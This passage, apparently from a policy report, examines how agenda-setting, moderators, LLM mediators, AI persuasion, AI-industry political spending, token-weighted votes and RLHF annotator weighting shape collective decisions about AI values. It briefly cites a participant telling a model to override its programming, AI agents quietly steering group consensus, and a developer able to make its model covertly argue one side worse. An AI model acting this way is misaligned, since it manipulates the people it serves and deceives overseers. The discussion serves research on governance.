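| Decline or both sides | Decline | Opinion | Opinion |

The option the chair holds back always wins. Members can counter this by voting strategically. Under the first order, group A can see that a win for "both sides" would lead to "decline", its last choice, winning. If it votes for "opinion" instead, "opinion" wins both rounds. But each of the three orders still produces a different winner, so a chair who expects strategic voting only has to pick another order.

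Such circles need an unusual spread of opinion. If every ranking is equally common, a large group has a circle about 9 percent of the time. Circles can't arise if everyone places the options on the same scale, say from most to least outspoken, and likes an option less the further it lies from their favourite. Group B breaks this pattern because it prefers both ends of the scale to the middle.

When majority preferences don't form a circle, the order of the votes no longer matters, but the list of options does. Suppose 30 members of a panel of 100 favour giving an opinion, 40 favour presenting both sides and 30 favour declining, and that "both sides" would beat either alternative by 70 to 30. If the organizer leaves it off the ballot and 25 of its 40 supporters prefer declining to an opinion, "decline" wins by 55 to 45. The panel then declines even though every ballot counted equally and 70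 members would have voted for "both sides" instead.

Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, note that ordinary polls collect opinions on a few options the pollster has chosen. So do Deliberative Polls, in which a random sample of the public studies and discusses an issue before answering. Online tools such as Polis let participants write their own statements and rate one another's. This weakens the organizer's control over wording, but whoever decides which statements participants see still controls part of the agenda.

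Revel and Pénigaud conclude that no collective will exists apart from the procedures used to find it. They would treat the output of AI tools for finding it as guidance, not a binding decision. Their premise is sound, but it also applies to elections, whose results are binding. An advisory result also lets the developer follow only the parts it likes (see "Whose input shapes AI systems today, and how is it weighted?").

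### Briefings and experts

Most people on a panel about AI will know little about how a model works, so they will depend on what the organizers give them to read. In 2010 the Peter G. Peterson Foundation, which is economically conservative, helped sponsor a national forum on the US budget. Critics feared that the foundation would influence the briefing materials and agenda, and lead participants to put cutting the deficit ahead of social spending.

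*Deliberation & the Challenge of Inequality* (Siu, 2017) describes how Deliberative Polls try to prevent this. Both sides of the dispute agree on the briefing materials before participants receive them. Experts from both sides then answer questions that participants have prepared in small groups. Participants therefore read and hear arguments they would usually avoid, and the experts can't choose which questions come up.

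This works best if a dispute has two recognized sides. In a dispute over a chatbot's answers on religion, an organizer could pair the developer with a civil-liberties group, or a church with an atheist association, but either pairing would leave somebody out. The developer also knows far more than anyone else about how its model behaves. A briefing written without the developer's help would probably contain mistakes, but if the briefing relied on the developer entirely, members couldn't check its claims about what is technically possible.

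### Who talks and who has influence

Karpowitz, Mendelberg and Shaker (2012), in *Gender Inequality in Deliberative Participation*, tested whether people with equal votes also take an equal part in discussion. They assigned 470 people to 94 groups of five and randomly varied the number of women in each group. Each group had to choose a rule for redistributing the money its members knew they would later earn from a task. A dice roll decided whether the group needed a majority or unanimity. All groups voted by secret ballot, and their unmoderated discussions lasted 25 minutes on average. The table gives the average share of talking time per person, which would be 20 percent if everyone spoke equally.

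| Women in the group | Majority rule: each woman | Majority rule: each man | Unanimity: each woman | Unanimity: each man |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.0% | 21.8% | 17.9% | 20.5% |
| 2 | 16.6% | 22.2% | 17.6% | 21.6% |
| 3 | 16.3% | 25.5% | 17.3% | 24.0% |
| 4 | 20.4% | 18.3% | 17.8% | 28.9% |

Under majority rule, a lone woman spoke about 60 percent as much as the average man in her group, but the gap disappeared once there were four women. Under unanimity, the gaps were small and statistically insignificant in groups with one or two women, while a lone man among four women took 28.9 percent of the speaking time. Karpowitz and colleagues think that unanimity encourages whichever sex is outnumbered to speak up, because the group needs everyone's consent. As a result, outnumbered women speak about as much as the men in their group, and outnumbered men speak much more than the women in theirs.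 The majority-rule groups with three women don't fit this account, but that may be due to chance, since there were only six to ten groups for each combination of voting rule and number of women.

Afterwards, participants privately named the most influential person in their group, and those who had talked more received more nominations. In Karpowitz and colleagues' statistical model, a rise in someone's share of the talk from 13 to 20 percent goes with about 50 percent more nominations. The researchers did not control how much each person talked, so the correlation may simply reflect persuasive people talking more. But Mendelberg, Karpowitz and Oliphant, in *Gender Inequality in Deliberation*, found a likely mechanism in how people interrupted each other. Under majority rule, outnumbered women received more negative interruptions than positive ones, and then both they and others saw them as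 less influential.

A member can be seen as influential without changing what the group wants. Siu measured changes in groups' views in five American Deliberative Polls, with 1,474 participants in 99 small groups. If discussion favours the privileged, most groups should move towards the views their privileged members held at the start. About half did. The proportion was 51.5 percent for movement towards men's views, 54.2 percent towards those of the more educated, 52.6 percent towards those of people with higher incomes and 48.4 percent towards those of white participants. The figure for education varied most, and reached 71.4 percent in one poll.

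Siu also found no significant difference in how much men and women spoke. In discussions of health care and education, nonwhite participants spoke for an average of 20 minutes each and white participants for 13. People who spoke more did not move the others towards their views, but Siu could test this in only two of the five polls, because the transcripts of the other three did not identify the speakers. Siu was deputy director of the Stanford centre for research on this kind of event, so she was not a disinterested judge.

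A larger set of 21 Deliberative Polls in several countries gives much the same result. For each group and issue, one can calculate

D = R · (A₂ − A₁)

where A₁ and A₂ are the group's average attitude before and after discussion, on a scale from 0 to 1. R is +1 if the advantaged members started above the group's average and −1 if they started below it. A positive D means that the group moved towards them. If a group starts at 0.60, its richer members start at 0.80 and the group ends at 0.585, D is −0.015.

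Across 2,601 combinations of group and issue, D averaged 0.008 for men, −0.013 for the better educated and almost exactly zero for people with higher incomes. D was positive slightly less than half the time. Participants did change their opinions, by about 0.2 on average. The advantaged and disadvantaged members moved towards each other, and the advantaged moved slightly further.

These results are good evidence against the claim that privileged people always win discussions. They are weaker evidence about the organizers' influence, because a slanted briefing that moved rich and poor members in the same direction could leave D near zero. D also doesn't detect the influence of one charismatic person in each group who is neither rich nor educated.

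The experiments also differ in ways that could explain their conflicting results. Karpowitz's groups had no moderator and had to reach a joint decision. Deliberative Polls have trained moderators, and participants record their opinions in private questionnaires without having to agree. Because the polls combine these features, they can't show which one matters most. A citizens' panel that has to agree on a text about a model's values would have moderators, like a Deliberative Poll, but would have to reach a joint decision, like Karpowitz's groups, so neither set of results settles how it would behave.

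### Moderators, speaking limits and secret ballots

Moderators at Deliberative Polls ask everyone for an opinion and encourage quiet members to speak. In the online polls that Siu studied, moderators could also mute people and rearrange the speaking queue. A moderator therefore has some power, since whoever speaks just before a break or a vote may leave a stronger impression.

Software can do part of this work. Stanford's online deliberation platform puts people in groups of 8 to 15 and has them exchange views without seeking consensus, according to *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (2026). In the discussions that *Beyond Polarization* (2026) analyses, an automated moderator kept a queue and limited each turn to 45 seconds. Changes of opinion in those discussions were correlated with well-reasoned arguments, but the correlation can't show that the queue was responsible.

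Limiting the length of each turn doesn't equalize total speaking time. If twelve people talk for an hour, an equal share is five minutes each. But if only four of them rejoin the queue after every turn, those four will take up most of the hour, with up to 15 minutes each. A queue that gives priority to whoever has spoken least would fix this, but it would also make it harder to reply to a point right after someone makes it.

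A secret ballot lets a member who said nothing vote against the one who said most, but it doesn't make the discussion equal. Karpowitz and colleagues measured gaps in talking time in groups that voted secretly. Secrecy helps more if it starts early. Deliberative Polls discourage shows of hands during the discussion because visible early votes can cause herding, as fake upvotes did in the experiment on comment ratings.

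Lupia and Norton (2017), in *Inequality is Always in the Room*, doubt that equal procedures are enough to let people express their visions of the common good on equal terms. Someone who has spent years in meetings knows how to phrase an objection as a general principle. A parent who describes what a chatbot told her son may be making the same objection, but a note-taker may record it as a personal story.

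### When a language model writes the group's statement

Organizers can now have a language model combine hundreds of contributions into one text. The best-known system for this is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine. Each participant writes an opinion. One model drafts several group statements, and another predicts how strongly each participant would endorse each draft. The system shows participants a draft with high predicted support, they criticize it, and the models revise it. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) reports that DeepMind tested the system in 2023 with 5,734 UK residents. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators more than 56 percent of the time.

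The predictions stand in for votes when the system chooses among drafts, so errors in them can act like unequal weights. Suppose the model understands four members of a group well, but a fifth has unusual views. It guesses that person's rating of each draft by going halfway towards the average of the other four:

r̂₅ = ½·r₅ + ½·(r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + r₄)/4

If the system then adds up all five ratings with a weight of 1, four members each have an effective weight of 1.125 and the fifth has 0.5. The fifth member can still reject the final statement, but can't vote for a better draft that the system never showed anyone.

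*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) reports that the Habermas Machine's first statements reflected majority and minority views roughly in proportion to their size, and that the versions revised after criticism gave minorities more than their proportional share. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* notes that support still tended to grow more for majority positions than for minority ones. Both findings can be true, because a statement can mention every objection and still move dissenters toward the majority more than it moves the majority toward them. Whether that shift is influence or learning depends on whether the majority had the better arguments, which these findings don't measure.

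Larger groups are a harder test. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) had models summarize 1,000 opinions at a time on questions about tariffs and about how AI changes people's lives. Participants had said whether they thought their own opinion was a minority one, so the researchers could compare how well the summaries represented each group. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) cites Zhu and colleagues (2025) as showing that summaries by language models systematically underrepresent minority views and that the order of the contributions affects the result. If order matters, whoever sorts the contributions has influence, even if they sort by time of arrival.

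Participants can also address the model directly. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) gives the example of a participant in a debate on Scottish independence who tells the model to override its programming and argue for leaving the UK. A model can also influence a group without being its mediator. In an experiment described in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026), AI agents that took part as ordinary members changed which conventions the groups settled on, through many small adjustments. An outsider may not be able to tell such a consensus from one that people reached alone.

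An AI mediator can also affect who joins a deliberation. In a study of 1,850 people in Germany, participants were less willing to join one that AI would help to run, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. That would seriously bias a panel on AI values, because fewer sceptics would take part. However, the participants were judging a description, and might have felt differently after seeing what the system wrote.

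*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) draws together several criticisms of these systems. One critic, Volpe, argues that optimizing for consensus may conflict with the purpose of deliberation, even on Habermas's own theory. A recurring complaint is that participants need to be able to trace how the system represented their contributions, contest it and change it, as well as endorse the resulting statement. Anyone in the room can recount a show of hands, but a member whose point is missing from a generated statement can't easily tell whether the others rejected it, the model misread it, or the model dropped it because it came near the end of a long list.

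Organizers could answer part of this complaint by publishing all the drafts, showing the predicted ratings beside real ones, and linking each sentence to the contributions behind it. These links would make the summary more accountable, but they would also let participants prove to someone who paid them which sentence is theirs. Secret ballots are designed to prevent this kind of proof. Organizers could instead let members check the links in private, or have an auditor trace a random sample, but either approach would make it harder for outsiders to confirm that the summary is fair.

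### Paid persuasion

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with increasingly skilled human persuaders. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text for about 14 minutes with an AI system or a person, and rated it again. The most skilled persuaders were 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. The AI systems still moved participants' ratings 4.6 points further than the debaters did.

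Training the debaters against the AI did not significantly improve their results. The gap closed only when the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a person. Normally it wrote 294 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with 12 when slowed down. False claims were associated with about as much persuasion as true ones, and participants could hardly tell which persuaders were less accurate.

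The AI was also more persuasive in a separate experiment, in which participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, a conversation with the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, while a conversation with a professional fundraiser raised it by about 7 pence.

Most of the effect on opinions had faded when the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. A campaign would therefore get the most for its money just before a vote, when the other side has the least time to respond.

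Suppose one side can afford AI conversations with 20 percent of voters, while the other has volunteers who can talk to 2 percent. If the effects carried over unchanged, the first side would move average agreement by 20 percent of 12.9 points, or about 2.6 points, and the second by 2 percent of 7.3 points, or about 0.15. The first side's effect would be nearly eighteen times as large, mostly because its money lets it reach ten times as many voters. The AI's greater skill accounts for a factor of less than two.

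That calculation assumes favorable conditions for the campaign. Hackenburg and colleagues paid people to stay in a long conversation, and few voters would spend 14 minutes talking to a stranger's chatbot. They also did not test what happens when both sides' systems argue with the same person. Cheap AI could even narrow the gap, since a small charity that can't afford professional canvassers might afford a chatbot.

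Equal access to AI systems would not remove every imbalance, because whoever supplies the systems can decide which positions the systems will argue for. This matters more for a decision about AI than for most others. If the public votes on a rule that would cost a developer money, and both campaigns use that developer's model, the developer can make it refuse one side's requests or argue that side's case a little worse, and neither campaign would easily notice.

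### AI money in the 2026 elections

The AI industry already spends money to influence elections in which every vote counts the same. Leading the Future, a super PAC, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million committed by backers including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. A super PAC is an American political group that may spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future wants a single, light set of national AI rules instead of separate state laws.

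Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored the state's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, and was running for Congress in a Democratic primary. Advertisements attacked his earlier work at Palantir, a data company whose customers include the US immigration authorities. Voters who saw them learned about an issue that many Democrats care about, but little about the disagreement over AI that had motivated the spending.

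On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Competing donations make it less likely that donors with one view of regulation will decide every race. But AI companies and their investors still pay for much of the campaigning on both sides, and people who use the products or lose work to them have no fund of comparable size.

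### Where argument ends and capture begins

One can reply that this is ordinary politics. Candidates have always differed in money and eloquence, and voters who hear a paid argument are still free to reject it. The US Supreme Court reasoned this way in *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), when it struck down limits on campaign spending. It called the idea of restricting some people's speech to strengthen the relative voice of others "wholly foreign to the First Amendment". On this account, money corrupts politics when it buys favours from officials, but not merely by paying for more speech. Later decisions based on similar reasoning led to super PACs.

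Many theorists of deliberation set a much stricter standard, that each speaker's influence should match the strength of their reasons. Pottle describes this ideal in *Democratic Equality Beyond Deliberation* and considers it incomplete. A persuader who wins by producing three times as many claims, true or false, fails this standard. An advertisement that attacks a candidate over immigration, but whose sponsors care about AI, also fails unless its charge would be a good reason to vote against the candidate even if nobody had paid to spread it.

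The test is hard to apply because the two sides disagree about which reasons are strong. Pottle adds that even perfect rules of debate can fail people if the available concepts mostly reflect the outlook of advantaged groups. A panel that discusses a chatbot in terms of "refusals" and "user satisfaction" is using its developer's vocabulary. If the chatbot describes someone unfairly to others, that person is not a user and would struggle to state the complaint in those words.

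John Rawls proposed a standard that avoids ranking reasons. He thought citizens with similar ability and motivation should have roughly the same chance of influencing policy, whatever their income. By this standard, an eloquent speaker may win, but a hundredfold difference in spending is unfair even if every advertisement is true. Kolodny's objection to unequal opportunities for influence supports much the same conclusion. But limits on spending don't restrict other advantages, such as owning a newspaper or being famous, and may make them count for more.

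These accounts differ on spending limits but agree more on disclosure. In the same judgment, the Supreme Court upheld rules that require campaigns to name their donors, and people can weigh an argument more easily if they know who paid for it. All of these accounts also give grounds to condemn a campaign that uses fake personas, because it deceives voters about how many people hold a view.

The free-speech argument is also weakest for panels, the setting that matters here, because it limits what a government may forbid in public debate. The organizers of a panel can give both sides equal time and ask members not to meet lobbyists, much as a court does with jurors. The right to speak doesn't include a right to talk privately with a juror. In an open vote with millions of participants, organizers can't control what people hear in this way, so the practical choice is between accepting some unequal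 persuasion and having fewer people vote under better conditions.

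## What happened when people voted on AI behaviour with equal and unequal power?

In two experiments, researchers let people vote on how an AI model should behave and varied how much power each voter had. Both took place on Inclusive.AI, a website that Tanusree Sharma and colleagues built with a grant from OpenAI, and both borrowed their voting rules from DAOs. They are the most direct tests so far of unequal voting power in collective decisions about AI values. We can learn a fair amount from them about how people feel when power is unequal, but much less about how unequal power changes the result.

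### Stereotypes in generated images

In *Inclusive.AI*, a 2024 report, Sharma, Kwon and colleagues asked 183 people what an image generator should do with a vague request. Half lived in the United States and half in Global South countries such as Bangladesh, India and Pakistan. Some were blind. Participants first saw a picture that OpenAI's DALL·E had made from the prompt "A nurse is helping a CEO" and discussed it with a chatbot. They then talked about stereotypes with one another on a forum and voted on four policies. The model could stay as it was, use additional information about the user, track and apply users' preferences, or rely on specific tags in the request.

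The software randomly assigned each person to one of four conditions. In two, everyone had the same number of tokens. In the other two, 20 percent of the participants, whom the researchers called early adopters, held 80 percent of the tokens. Within each pair, one group used quadratic voting, in which each further vote on an option takes more tokens. The other used what the report calls ranked voting, in which people spread their tokens over the options according to preference. The table gives the average share of their own tokens that 102 of the participants put on each policy.

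| Condition | People | Keep the model | Use more user information | Track preferences | Use tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic, equal tokens | 26 | 16.3% | 16.0% | 32.2% | 25.8% |
| Quadratic, 20/80 | 24 | 9.0% | 14.9% | 33.6% | 26.5% |
| Ranked, equal tokens | 27 | 14.8% | 25.5% | 32.0% | 21.0% |
| Ranked, 20/80 | 25 | 11.3% | 28.0% | 30.1% | 23.4% |

(The rows add up to between 84 and 93 percent, perhaps because some people left tokens unspent.)

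Tracking preferences came first in all four groups. The distribution of tokens had no significant effect on how people divided them (p about 0.63). If distribution made no difference, chance alone would produce differences at least this large about 63 percent of the time. The voting method seemed to matter (p about 0.02), with people putting about 11 percentage points less on using additional user information under quadratic voting. That result is fragile, because p rose to 0.107 when Sharma and colleagues allowed for the effects of method and distribution to depend on each other. They suspect that a larger sample would confirm the effect of the voting method.

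The report labels part of this analysis "Global South" and treats blind users separately. Among blind users, the effect of token distribution had a p-value of 0.08, which Sharma and colleagues call significant although it is above the usual threshold of 0.05. Results under the two distributions differed visibly only with ranked voting.

Participants also rated the process, mostly on five-point scales, and rated it better under equal power. People with equal tokens were almost a full point less inclined to think that the distribution of power could bring unexpected outcomes. Sharma and colleagues report that they also found the process more decisive. The coefficient is negative (−0.43), which fits that reading only if the questionnaire asked whether the process was *in*decisive, as the questionnaire for the second experiment did. They also report that equal power was better at maintaining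 order, but that coefficient is negative too, and the question's wording doesn't explain why.

People rated quadratic voting as fairer (p = 0.037) but lower on civil liberties and participation. These smaller effects are hard to interpret because, with 23 ratings and two factors to test, chance alone would produce two or three results with p below 0.05. The findings on decisiveness and unexpected outcomes are too strong to dismiss as chance (both p < 0.001).

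Accounts of the experiment differ on its size. Penn State's *Democratic approach to challenge, improve AI tools* reports 177 participants and lists OpenAI among the collaborators, while a University of Illinois project page, *Engaging Underserved Populations in Democratic Decision-Making on AI*, reports 235. Different rules for excluding people might explain the gap. The figures given earlier all come from the 2024 report. A peer-reviewed version, *Democratic governance through DAO-based deliberation and voting for inclusive decision making*, has since appeared.

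### Summaries of a presidential debate

The closest thing to a replication came from the same group. In *Aligning AI with Public Values* (2025), Sharma, Potter and colleagues applied the design to how a model interprets political video. They first showed ten journalists and media specialists a clip of a US presidential debate and ChatGPT's summary of it. The journalists found the summary accurate but flat, because it left out the tone, the conflict and the personal attacks.

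The main experiment had 114 participants, all US residents who used generative AI. Each received $30. They looked at GPT-4's interpretation of a six-minute clip from a 2020 debate, discussed it with a chatbot and then with each other, and had 48 hours to vote. The table shows how they divided their tokens.

| Condition | People | Keep the model | More specific facts | User feedback loop | Analyse speakers' emotions |
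|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic, equal tokens | 29 | 8.1% | 43.0% | 15.2% | 26.0% |
| Quadratic, 20/80 | 30 | 11.9% | 32.7% | 21.9% | 30.8% |
| Ranked, equal tokens | 27 | 11.9% | 39.4% | 19.0% | 29.3% |
| Ranked, 20/80 | 28 | 14.0% | 40.4% | 18.8% | 24.2% |

More specific facts came first in every group, and emotional analysis came second. According to Sharma, Potter and colleagues (2024), an earlier version of the paper with the questionnaire attached, the researchers added both options after a pilot study, in place of "Context-Aware Adaptation" and "Advanced Modality Integration Technique". The two options that ordinary people had helped to write beat the two that came straight from the researchers' reading, which illustrates how much the list of options matters.

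In the 20/80 groups, the gap between emotional analysis and the feedback loop narrowed by 1.8 points under quadratic voting and 4.9 under ranked voting. Sharma and colleagues attribute this to the influence of early adopters, but people's answers varied so much that the standard error of such a change is roughly seven to nine points in groups of this size. The largest difference between equal and unequal tokens, a ten-point drop for specific facts under quadratic voting, could also easily be due to chance. They write in the abstract that voting methods "significantly influence outcomes", but their tests between conditions compare only people's ratings of the process, not how the groups divided their tokens.

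Participants with equal tokens rated political equality 0.8 points higher, and they worried less about unexpected outcomes, especially if they also used quadratic voting. The preference for equal power agrees with the first experiment, so it is probably real. It is also not very surprising, because the voting page displayed people's voting power, and someone who learns that a few participants hold most of the tokens will naturally rate the process as less equal. However, overall satisfaction was highest for quadratic voting with unequal tokens, at 4.17 out of 5, compared with 3.89 when tokens were equal.

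Some participants doubted that developers would act on the result. A blind participant in the first experiment feared that developers might find it too much work to meet disabled people's needs.

### Why random tokens say little about wealth

Sharma and colleagues tested whether people vote differently when power is unequal, so p = 0.63 does not show that unequal power is harmless. A group's decision can change even if nobody votes differently. The researchers measured how each person divided their own tokens and gave every person the same weight in the average, but under the 20/80 split, an early adopter has 16 times as many tokens as anyone who isn't one. Suppose an early adopter with 16 tokens puts half of them on an option and someone with one token puts a quarter of it there. The average share is 37.5 percent, but the option receives 8.25 of the 17 tokens, or 48.5 percent.

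The experiments were also too small to settle that narrower question. They could easily have missed a shift in behaviour smaller than about 11 percentage points on an option. That is the smallest difference that a comparison of about 50 people with equal tokens and about 50 with unequal ones has an 80 percent chance of detecting, given the spread of answers in the first experiment.

The more serious limitation is that chance decided who got the large holdings. The early adopters were therefore a random sample of their group, and on average they wanted the same things as everyone else. In that case, unequal weights make a result noisier without biasing it.

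One can calculate how much noisier. If participant i has weight wᵢ, the result varies as much as one from

(w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)² / (w₁² + w₂² + … + wₙ²)

equal voters. Suppose 20 of 100 people hold 80 percent of the tokens, so each of them has 4 percent and each of the other 80 has 0.25 percent. The weights add up to 1 and their squares to 0.0325, so the effective number of voters is 1 / 0.0325, or about 31. If 55 percent of the wider public support an option, a random panel of 100 equal voters will back it about 84 percent of the time. With the tokens split this way, that falls to a little over 70 percent.

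Under the same 20/80 split, a group of 25, about the size of those in the first experiment, has only five early adopters and about eight effective voters. Sharma and colleagues report that different voting configurations led to different winning options, but with so few effective voters in the 20/80 groups, a different winner could easily be due to chance.

Real wealth can skew a vote systematically, unlike random tokens, because people with money tend to differ from people without it. Suppose the 20 large holders favour an option by 70 to 30 and the other 80 people oppose it by 60 to 40. With one vote per person, the option loses with 46 percent support (14 large holders and 32 others), but it wins with 64 percent (0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 40) when votes are counted by tokens.

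Quadratic voting would reduce this but not prevent it. If each holder uses one account and puts all their tokens on one side, someone with 16 times the tokens gets four times the votes, so the large holders would cast half of all votes.

| Rule | Say held by the 20 large holders | Effective number of voters | Support for the option |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vote each | 20% | 100 | 46% |
| Quadratic | 50% | 64 | 55% |
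| Each token counts in full | 80% | 31 | 64% |

The gap between tokens and heads is the large holders' extra share of the say multiplied by the difference in support between the two groups:

(0.8 − 0.2) × (0.7 − 0.4) = 0.18

Random assignment makes the second factor zero on average, so the average gap is also zero, whatever the first factor is. If 40 percent of the other 80 people support an option, the large holders don't need to differ much from them to reverse the result. The option gets a majority of tokens if more than 52.5 percent of the large holders support it, but a majority of people only if more than 90 percent do.

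Adding voters doesn't close the gap either. With 10,000 people and the same split of tokens, the random error shrinks to about one percentage point, but the gap stays at 18 points.

The second experiment gave weak evidence that such differences exist on AI questions. Republicans seemed less keen than Democrats on more specific facts (p = 0.084) and keener on a user feedback loop (p = 0.054). Neither result is firm, but if they are right, giving one party's supporters more tokens would have shifted the vote.

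### What a better experiment would measure

The simplest improvement is to ask people for their preferences once, then count the same ballots with one vote per person, with votes weighted by tokens, and under a quadratic rule. Any difference in the results would come from the rule, because the voters and their opinions would be the same. Sharma and colleagues could probably do some of this with their existing data by weighting each ballot by how often the person uses AI. More than half of the participants in the first experiment used an AI assistant almost every day, and they resemble real early adopters more closely than a random fifth of the sample does.

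Recounting can't show whether people behave differently when they know that others have more power. People with few tokens might stop voting, and those with many might feel responsible for everyone else or just vote for what they want. Testing this requires at least three conditions: equal tokens, randomly unequal tokens, and tokens tied to income or bought with participants' own money. Comparing the first two would isolate the reaction to inequality, while comparing the last two would show what happens when wealth and opinion are correlated. Buying also selects people who care about the issue, so the researchers would have to ask participants separately how much they care.

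They would also need many groups. Each vote produces only one winner, however many people take part, so comparing winners requires repeated votes. In a group of 25 with a 20/80 split, chance alone typically moves the token result by about 18 points, as much as the gap in the example above. Detecting a gap of that size reliably would take roughly ten such groups per condition. Karpowitz and colleagues, who studied talking time, used 94 small groups for a similar reason. The researchers should also name their main outcome in advance, so that readers know which of several dozen tests to rely on.

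Turnout and unspent tokens are worth recording in their own right. In the first experiment, the quadratic group with unequal tokens accounted for 84 percent of its tokens on average, the lowest figure of the four groups. This might mean that people with few tokens had given up, or it may mean nothing, since the equivalent group in the second experiment accounted for 97 percent.

Votes that change a real model are harder to arrange, but people may vote more carefully, or be more willing to buy influence, when the result has an effect. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the field, concludes that community governance of AI alignment "has been explored but not put into practice". It attributes this to the difficulty of combining the values of different groups and the poor fit between decentralized voting and centralized AI companies. Token votes already decide some matters at Bittensor,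 a decentralized network for training AI, including how it distributes rewards. Researchers could compare how large and small holders vote there, with tokens that people really own. But those votes are mostly about running the network and paying its participants, and someone's opinion on rewards is a poor guide to how they would want a chatbot to talk about abortion.

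## Whose input shapes AI systems today, and how is it weighted?

The votes in the Inclusive.AI experiments did not change any model in public use, but people outside a developer's staff influence working AI systems in other ways. Developers train models on people's choices between answers, and some consult the public about their written rules. On Bittensor, a network that pays people to run AI models, token holders help decide which outputs earn money.

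| Practice | Who takes part | What sets a person's weight | Who chooses the question | Who can set the result aside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on preferences | Contractors and users | How many choices they make, sometimes adjusted for estimated quality | The developer | The developer |
| Public consultation | Samples of roughly a thousand people | Mostly one person, one voice | The developer and its research partners | The developer |
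| Bittensor | Validators backed by tokens | Number of tokens | The owner of each subnetwork | Whoever holds the network's administrator keys |

### How choices between answers become a score

The usual way to train on preferences is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Annotators see two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. The developer then trains a second model, the reward model, to give each answer a score r so that

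P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

An annotator has a 50 percent chance of preferring answer A when the two answers have equal scores, and about a 73 percent chance when A scores one point higher. Finally, the developer adjusts the chatbot so that its answers get higher scores.

The developer fits the scores to all the choices at once, usually ignoring who made them, so an annotator who makes more choices has more weight. Suppose four annotators make 100 comparisons each and always prefer "lay out both sides" of the abortion question, while a fifth makes 600 and always prefers "give an opinion". "Give an opinion" wins 60 percent of the comparisons, so its score is 0.41 points higher. A chatbot that reproduces these odds gives its opinion six times out of ten, and one trained to always pick the higher-scoring response gives it every time. The fifth annotator has 60 percent of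 the weight, the same share as the large token holder in the first section's example, but got it by making more comparisons instead of buying tokens.

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues prove a general version of this in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026). A model trained on pooled choices has the same average effect on everyone's welfare as one that picks an annotator at random for each query and makes that person's choice. An annotator's chance of being picked is their share of the labels on that query. The proof assumes that preferences are weighted sums of a fixed list of features, and that users ask the same mix of questions as the annotators saw. Neither assumption is quite true in practice, but the result shows that a developer, intentionally or not, sets people's weights when it assigns the labeling work.

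Developers also decide whom to hire as annotators. For InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, chosen partly because their judgements agreed with its researchers'. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) lists the choices that every such project faces, including whether annotators should represent the population and whether to drop someone who gives too many unexpected answers. It finds that developers differ widely in these choices and often explain them only partly or not at all. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that a model trained on the pooled labels of an unrepresentative group of contractors follows an implicit voting rule, not society's preferences.

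Ordinary users also supply preferences when a chatbot shows them two answers and asks which is better. *Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes weighting these preferences by quality. Its method shows users answers from two models, one known to be stronger, and treats those who prefer the stronger model's answers as more careful. This works for arithmetic, but on a question of values, someone may prefer the weaker model's answer because it is less preachy. The method would then give that person less weight for disagreeing with the developer about what makes a model good, much as reputation systems penalize people who disagree with the consensus.

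### What exaggeration does to a mean and a median

Suppose five people rate how outspoken a chatbot should be about abortion, from 0 (always decline to answer) to 10 (always give an opinion). Their honest ratings are 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, so the mean and the median (the middle rating) are both 4. The table shows what happens if the fifth person, who wants a 6, reports a different rating.

| Fifth person's rating | Mean | Median |
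|---|---|---|
| 6 (honest) | 4.0 | 4 |
| 10 | 4.8 | 4 |
| 0 | 2.8 | 3 |

Under the mean, the fifth person can move the result closer to what they want by exaggerating. If the scale had no upper limit, a rating of 16 would bring the mean to exactly 6. Under the median, a higher rating changes nothing, and the fifth person can move the result only by reporting less than 4, which moves it further from what they want. Social choice theorists call a rule strategyproof if nobody can ever gain by misreporting.

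The median achieves this because it doesn't depend on how far people are from the middle. If the ratings were 4, 4, 4, 10 and 10, the median would still be 4, and the two people who wanted a much more outspoken chatbot would have no effect on it. The median also protects a group only from people with less than half the weight. If one of the five had 60 percent of the weight, the weighted median would be whatever that person reported.

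Annotators who can only choose between two answers can't inflate a score, but they can still misrepresent what they value. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example with two annotators and two features, here called detail and balance. The first annotator values only detail and the second only balance. Answer A scores 0.5 on both features, while answer B scores 0.75 on detail and 0 on balance. The developer estimates what each annotator values and picks the answer with the higher total. If both annotators are honest, A wins with a total of 1 against 0.75. But the first annotator can choose answers as if balance were a fault. A's apparent total then falls to 0.5, so B wins. This raises the first annotator's benefit from 0.5 to 0.75 and cuts the second's from 0.5 to 0.

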